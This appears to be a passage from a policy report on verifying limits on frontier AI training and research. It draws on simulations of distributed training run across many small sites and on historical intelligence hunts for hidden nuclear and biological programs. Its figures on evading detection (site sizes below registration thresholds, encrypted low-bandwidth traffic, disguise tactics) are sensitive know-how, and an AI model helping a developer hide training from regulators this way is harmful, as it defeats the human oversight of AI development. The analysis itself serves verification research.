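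Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to test how far a developer could take this. He assumed that each site had no more than 16 H100-equivalents, the level above which the draft treaty would require registration. He also assumed that the sites were connected at 100 megabits per second, compared with 400 gigabits per second or more between servers in a data center, and that training could last about two years.

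The simulator subtracts two kinds of losses:

effective FLOP = FLOP performed × efficiency of distributed training

quality-adjusted FLOP = effective FLOP × adjustment for model size

The first loss occurs mainly because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The second occurs because a small site doesn't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. The last column of the table shows how much computation a developer with one data center and a well-chosen model size would need to train an equally good model.

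| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | Effective FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Limit in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

A site with 16 H100-equivalents draws about 16 kW. A thermal satellite has essentially no chance of distinguishing such a site from a shop or a small office, so NRO satellites could miss all 101 sites in the second row.

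The larger runs look much less attractive to a developer after accounting for both losses. The $3.8 billion network in the last row would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data center. At Rahman's prices, 10,000 H100s with their servers and network would cost about $500 million and could do that much training in 69 days. A government that thought it could hide one 10 MW building would have little reason to run thousands of tiny sites instead.

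A government hiding from satellites could instead use ten larger sites of 5 MW each, still below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to work well. Together, the ten sites would hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, before losses. Rahman finds that costs rise much less steeply when sites can be larger. A few medium-sized sites therefore seem a more serious problem for the NRO than thousands of small ones.

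Evidence for large distributed runs is still limited. The largest published distributed run, which trained a model called Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Rahman based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to much larger numbers. He considers it a robust conclusion that distributed runs can exceed the proposed limits, but stresses that the exact figures become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

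The sites have to communicate, so the NSA could search internet traffic for signs of distributed training. Rahman concludes that such a search would probably fail. He calculates that each small site could reach 10^25 FLOP as part of a network while sending less than 40 megabits per second, which is less than the 57 that the average American home connection can upload. The operator would normally encrypt the traffic and could also vary its timing and volume.

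He has more confidence in chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. A distributed run wastes computation, so it needs more chips than a run in one building. The 4,706 sites in the last row would hold about 75,000 H100s, more than a tenth of the capacity that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Someone would also have to rent thousands of rooms and pay people to install and repair the machines. Each site gives the NSA or a human source another chance to hear about the project, and a longer run gives them more time.

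### Research that needs few chips

A developer can also make progress without a large training run by finding methods that get more out of the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with a ban on such research. Scher works at the same institute as Rahman and favors an international halt to superintelligence development.

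According to a 2025 study that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the technical innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. A server with eight H100s could do that much computation in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

The other half needed more. Developers also report that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and other research has found that some of the most important innovations vary in benefit with scale. A secret group could therefore collect promising ideas on one server, but it would need a larger and more visible site to find out which of them were useful for a frontier model.

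For this kind of work, people are easier to follow than machines. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, with a range of thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. An agency might be able to notice when 50 well-known researchers stopped publishing, changed employers or moved to the same city, though it could not read the messages of every software engineer in China.

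Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban and ranks the ones aimed at secret projects by their likely costs and benefits. Whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence gathering on organizations and people already known to be capable of the work. Here he suggests intercepting communications, using financial records to detect chip rentals and hiring, and talking to researchers and those close to them. Searching for unknown groups comes third. Satellites are not on this list as a separate method, since a research group with one server has almost nothing for them to photograph.

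The ranking is informal and assumes an agreement that makes the research illegal. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, which would leave fewer people to watch. Today the research is legal and thousands of people discuss it openly, so the NSA would have to pick out the few projects a government wanted to keep secret.

Even this advantage may not last. AI companies are trying to automate research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it by the time any agreement takes effect. Anyone with enough hardware can copy such a system, and he thinks an AI researcher would be considerably harder to detect than a human one. A secret project would then need fewer employees, leaving fewer people who might reveal it or whose messages the NSA could intercept.

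## How intelligence agencies fared with hidden weapons programs

American intelligence agencies have spent decades looking for what other governments wanted to hide, and most of the best-documented searches were for weapons programs. The agencies did best when a treaty required the other side to keep its weapons visible. Without such a treaty, they often identified secret sites years late, and in Iraq they reported weapons programs that did not exist.

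### How treaties made weapons countable

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit nuclear missiles and missile defenses in 1972. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the Soviets refused inspections because they feared espionage. Each side therefore had to check the other's compliance with its own national technical means, mainly satellites.

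The arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes the rules that made this workable. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, neither side could interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them, but neither had to change how it already built and assembled its weapons. The treaties never defined national technical means. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, says the omission was intentional, to leave both sides some freedom in how they watched each other.

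Later agreements made weapons easier to count from above. SALT II, signed in 1979, required bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles to look different from those that did not, so the US Air Force added rounded fairings to the wings of some B-52s, where Soviet satellites could see them. Under other treaties, a country had to open the roofs of its missile shelters so the other side could photograph what was inside.

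New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, was signed in 2010 and relied heavily on such rules. It allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with 1,550 warheads. Neither side routinely kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero. The treaty instead counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. A new silo counted from the day its builders first installed and closed the door. Deployed missile launchers had to be based at missile bases, so analysts could concentrate on a list of known places.

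The United States and the Soviet Union abided by SALT II until 1986 without inspections, although the US Senate never ratified it, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025). Treaties added inspections and data exchanges from the 1980s, but both countries still collected most of the information they needed with their own satellites and sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

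This is a good record, but the agencies were not severely tested. Baker points out that neither side is widely thought to have tried to build a secret force far above the limits, which would have been the worst violation. They may have expected to be caught, or they may not have wanted to cheat on that scale.

None of these rules covers data centers. No government has promised to leave its cooling units uncovered or to put its AI chips only at listed sites.

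### The end of New START

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sending data. American analysts then had to work without inspections or Russian declarations. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors had made 18 visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

They could still track Russia's forces overall. The State Department reported no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. It thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that this assessment came from national technical means. The assessment was uncertain because the warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, where a satellite can't count them.

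The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) that President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and that on the day the treaty expired he said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. China declined to join disarmament talks. Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

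*After New START* (2026) observes that the United States now has to rely mainly on national technical means, such as satellites, to assess Russian forces. Russia is also no longer bound by New START's promises not to interfere with those means or hide weapons from them.

Morić and Korda propose replacing inspections with remote cooperation. Each side would open its silo doors when the other's satellites passed over, and paint codes on its bombers and mobile launchers. Morić and Korda accept that this could not show whether an exposed warhead was real or a decoy. Like the old treaties, it would also require governments to agree to be watched.

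### Secret sites in Iran and Syria

An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or a bomb. Iran began building one at Natanz around 2000 and later buried its large halls. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, published commercial satellite images and identified the site as a centrifuge plant. According to several accounts, American intelligence knew about Natanz before the opposition group made it public.

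The laboratory work behind the plant stayed hidden much longer. Iran had tested centrifuges in a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric, which it passed off as a watch factory. In November 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reported that Iran's centrifuge program had been running for 18 years. Western agencies had noticed suspicious purchases in the 1990s, but an order for parts doesn't always show where the buyer will use them.

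Iran built its second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran had declared it to the IAEA. American officials said they had watched the site for several years but had become confident of its purpose only that year. Satellites could photograph the tunnel entrances and the excavated rock, but tunnels have many possible uses. The officials did not say which source had first led them to the site.

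The Syrian case is better documented, because the US government released the transcript of an intelligence briefing in April 2008. Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, in 2001 with North Korean help. In 2005 American agencies received indications that North Koreans were working on a project somewhere in that region. Analysts searched images of the whole area and found a large, unexplained building in a canyon. Its outer shell was already complete, and the Syrians had disguised its shape with extra walls and a false roof. They had also avoided building a cooling tower by piping water from the river.

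The agencies identified the reactor in 2007, when they obtained photographs taken inside it. Press accounts say Israeli intelligence copied the photographs from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the reactor that September.

Paperwork later supported the finding. Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, and told the IAEA that it was for hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing, according to an IAEA report that Baker quotes. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

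### The Soviet biological program and India's tests

In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, an organization that outwardly made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites.

American agencies got one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but declassified American reports, which the National Security Archive published in 2001, show that analysts soon suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. The reports drew heavily on accounts from Soviet emigrants. Suspecting one laboratory did not reveal the program's network of civilian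 institutes. The agencies learned the network's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989.

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 were a different kind of failure, because the agencies already knew the site. American satellites had photographed preparations for a test at Pokhran in 1995. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India called off the test. Indian engineers learned from the confrontation what the satellites could see. *Weapons of Peace* (2000), by the journalist Raj Chengappa, describes how they later worked mostly at night, returned heavy machines to their usual places by morning and dressed visiting scientists in army uniforms.

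The CIA asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why the agencies had given no warning of India's nuclear tests. He told reporters in June 1998 that analysts had assumed India's new government would not act on its campaign promises about nuclear weapons. He also found that the agencies collected more images than their analysts could examine. According to press reports, a satellite had photographed clear signs of preparation hours before the first explosions, but nobody studied the images in time.

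A data center's owner could copy some of these methods, such as night deliveries and misleading vehicles, at little expense. A government that publicly accuses a rival of running a particular AI site risks revealing what it noticed, which would help the rival hide the next one.

### Iraq, where the agencies found too much

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of either kind and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

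Satellite images contributed to the error. Analysts saw tanker trucks at ammunition depots and took them for decontamination vehicles, a sign of chemical weapons, but ordinary water trucks and fire trucks looked similar. Analysts also thought activity at the depots was increasing. The commission found that the apparent increase may have resulted from the agencies photographing the sites more often.

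Analysts could easily make the same mistake with data centers. If the NRO took twice as many images of a Chinese industrial park, NGA's analysts might record twice as many truck deliveries even if activity at the site hadn't changed. They would have to compare deliveries per image, and allow for the time of day, before concluding that construction had sped up.

The purchasing evidence was misleading too. Iraq had ordered tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, which CIA analysts believed were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Energy Department thought another use more likely, and the commission concluded that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball supplied much of the case for mobile biological laboratories, but he had made up his account. Signals intelligence did little to correct these errors because the NSA had collected almost nothing useful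 on Iraq's weapons programs.

Analysts were also suspicious because they had underestimated Iraq before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come much closer to a nuclear weapon than American agencies had believed. In 2002, analysts who found no proof of a program tended to conclude that Iraq was hiding it well.

### What satellites contributed

The table leaves out Iraq in 2002, where there was no program to find. The dates are approximate because the public record often shows when a government announced a discovery but not when it made the discovery.

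| Program | Time until outsiders identified it | What revealed its purpose | What satellites contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2 years or less | Not fully public | Confirmed the site and measured the halls |
| Iran's centrifuge research | Up to 18 years | Exiles, inspectors | Almost nothing |
| Fordow | At least 3 years | Several undisclosed sources | Showed tunneling |
| Al-Kibar | 6 years | Photographs from inside | Found the building after a lead |
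| Soviet biological weapons | About 15 years | A defector | Showed ordinary-looking plants |
| India's 1998 tests | Only after the first explosions | India's announcement | Recorded signs that analysts saw too late |

The order of events is clearest in the Syrian case. Other sources pointed to a building, and satellites then found and measured it but did not establish what it was for. Too little is on record about Fordow to tell which evidence came first. India in 1995 shows that satellites can give the first warning at a site that analysts already watch.

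Analysts need leads because there is so much ground to search. An analyst can review only about 100 square kilometers of high-resolution imagery a day, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). Iran covers about 1.6 million square kilometers, so one analyst would need 16,000 working days, or more than 60 years, to review the whole country once. Software now shortens the work, but someone has to specify what it should look for.

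Private researchers followed the same order when they discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that the lead was a short video on Chinese state television. A colleague used it to locate a training area where inflatable domes covered silos under construction. Researchers then searched for similar domes and found three more silo fields within a month. The domes hid each silo but made the fields easier to recognize. Secret data centers might be recognizable in the same way if they used a standard canopy over their cooling equipment.

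Iran's workshop supports the idea that small laboratories stay hidden longest, but the Soviet program, Biopreparat, was enormous. It escaped notice because its buildings had a believable civilian purpose, which seems to have protected it better than small size would have.

These cases may also make the agencies look better than they were, since nobody can list the programs that remain secret. Baker doubts that many secret nuclear programs exist, because states that build a bomb usually want others to know and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Both reasons are weaker for AI. A government could use a secret model for years to break into foreign networks and would gain nothing by announcing it.

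### Enrichment plants and data centers

A large data center is easier to find than an enrichment plant in one important respect, because it uses far more electricity. Making enough enriched uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. A plant that made one bomb's worth a year would therefore draw:

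5,000 units × 50 kilowatt-hours / 8,760 hours = about 29 kW

Older centrifuges need more electricity, but even at four times that rate the plant would draw only about 115 kW. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, nearly 90 times as much.

Intelligence agencies would have less time to find a hidden data center than they had to find Syria's reactor. Syria worked on the reactor for six years, which gave the agencies time to follow a vague lead. xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, in Memphis, in 122 days. If analysts took as long to identify a hidden data center as they took to identify Fordow, its owner could complete several 90-day training runs first. Bombing al-Kibar ended Syria's project there, but destroying a data center after a training run would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

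Uranium also leaves traces that chips do not. IAEA inspectors who wiped surfaces at the Kalaye workshop in 2003 found particles of enriched uranium, even though Iran had renovated the building. If an operator removed the chips from a data hall before an inspection, no residue would show that anyone had trained a model there. Inspectors would have to rely on records, witnesses and any power and cooling equipment still in place.

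Finding an undeclared data center also proves less than finding an undeclared nuclear plant. Most states have promised to declare their nuclear material, and they rarely have a peaceful reason to keep a nuclear plant secret, so a picture of an undeclared enrichment hall is close to proof of a violation. An undeclared data center may belong to a bank, and no treaty requires its owner to tell foreign governments about it. Even under an AI agreement, analysts would have to show what the chips were doing.

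A data center resembles a Biopreparat institute more than it resembles Natanz, in that it has many lawful counterparts that look the same from outside. But a vaccine plant doesn't need 10 MW of cooling, so the comparison is most worrying for AI projects small enough to fit in an ordinary office or factory.

### Encouraging and discouraging readings

Baker finds the nuclear record encouraging because the strongest verification systems have had no known major failure and grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors originally checked only the sites that states declared, and missed secret work in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After Iraq came close to a bomb, governments negotiated stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites. Baker thinks AI verification could develop in the same way if governments started early with a limited system and engineers found a way to inspect chips without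 exposing companies' secrets.

He also argues that states have already accepted comparable intrusions. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. A list of data centers seems a modest request by comparison.

However, the stronger inspections have a short record. By Baker's count, Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while subject to them. Inspectors detected undeclared work there after governments tipped them off about at least some of the sites. Baker considers such tips from intelligence agencies irreplaceable because the IAEA has no comparable way of its own to search a whole country.

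Scher is less hopeful. He thinks secret AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only the chips and data centers leave much of a physical trace. He also cites as a warning the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal. No state has ever used this power.

Baker and Scher disagree less than they seem to, because Baker is mainly concerned with training on thousands of specialized chips under an agreement, while Scher is concerned with research that may need only a few. For the NRO and the NSA today, the cases in Iran, Syria and the Soviet Union are a closer guide than the treaties, because no AI agreement gives them declarations to check or inspectors to send. If they find a suspicious hall in Inner Mongolia, they will have to work out what it is from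 outside or find a source who has been in it.
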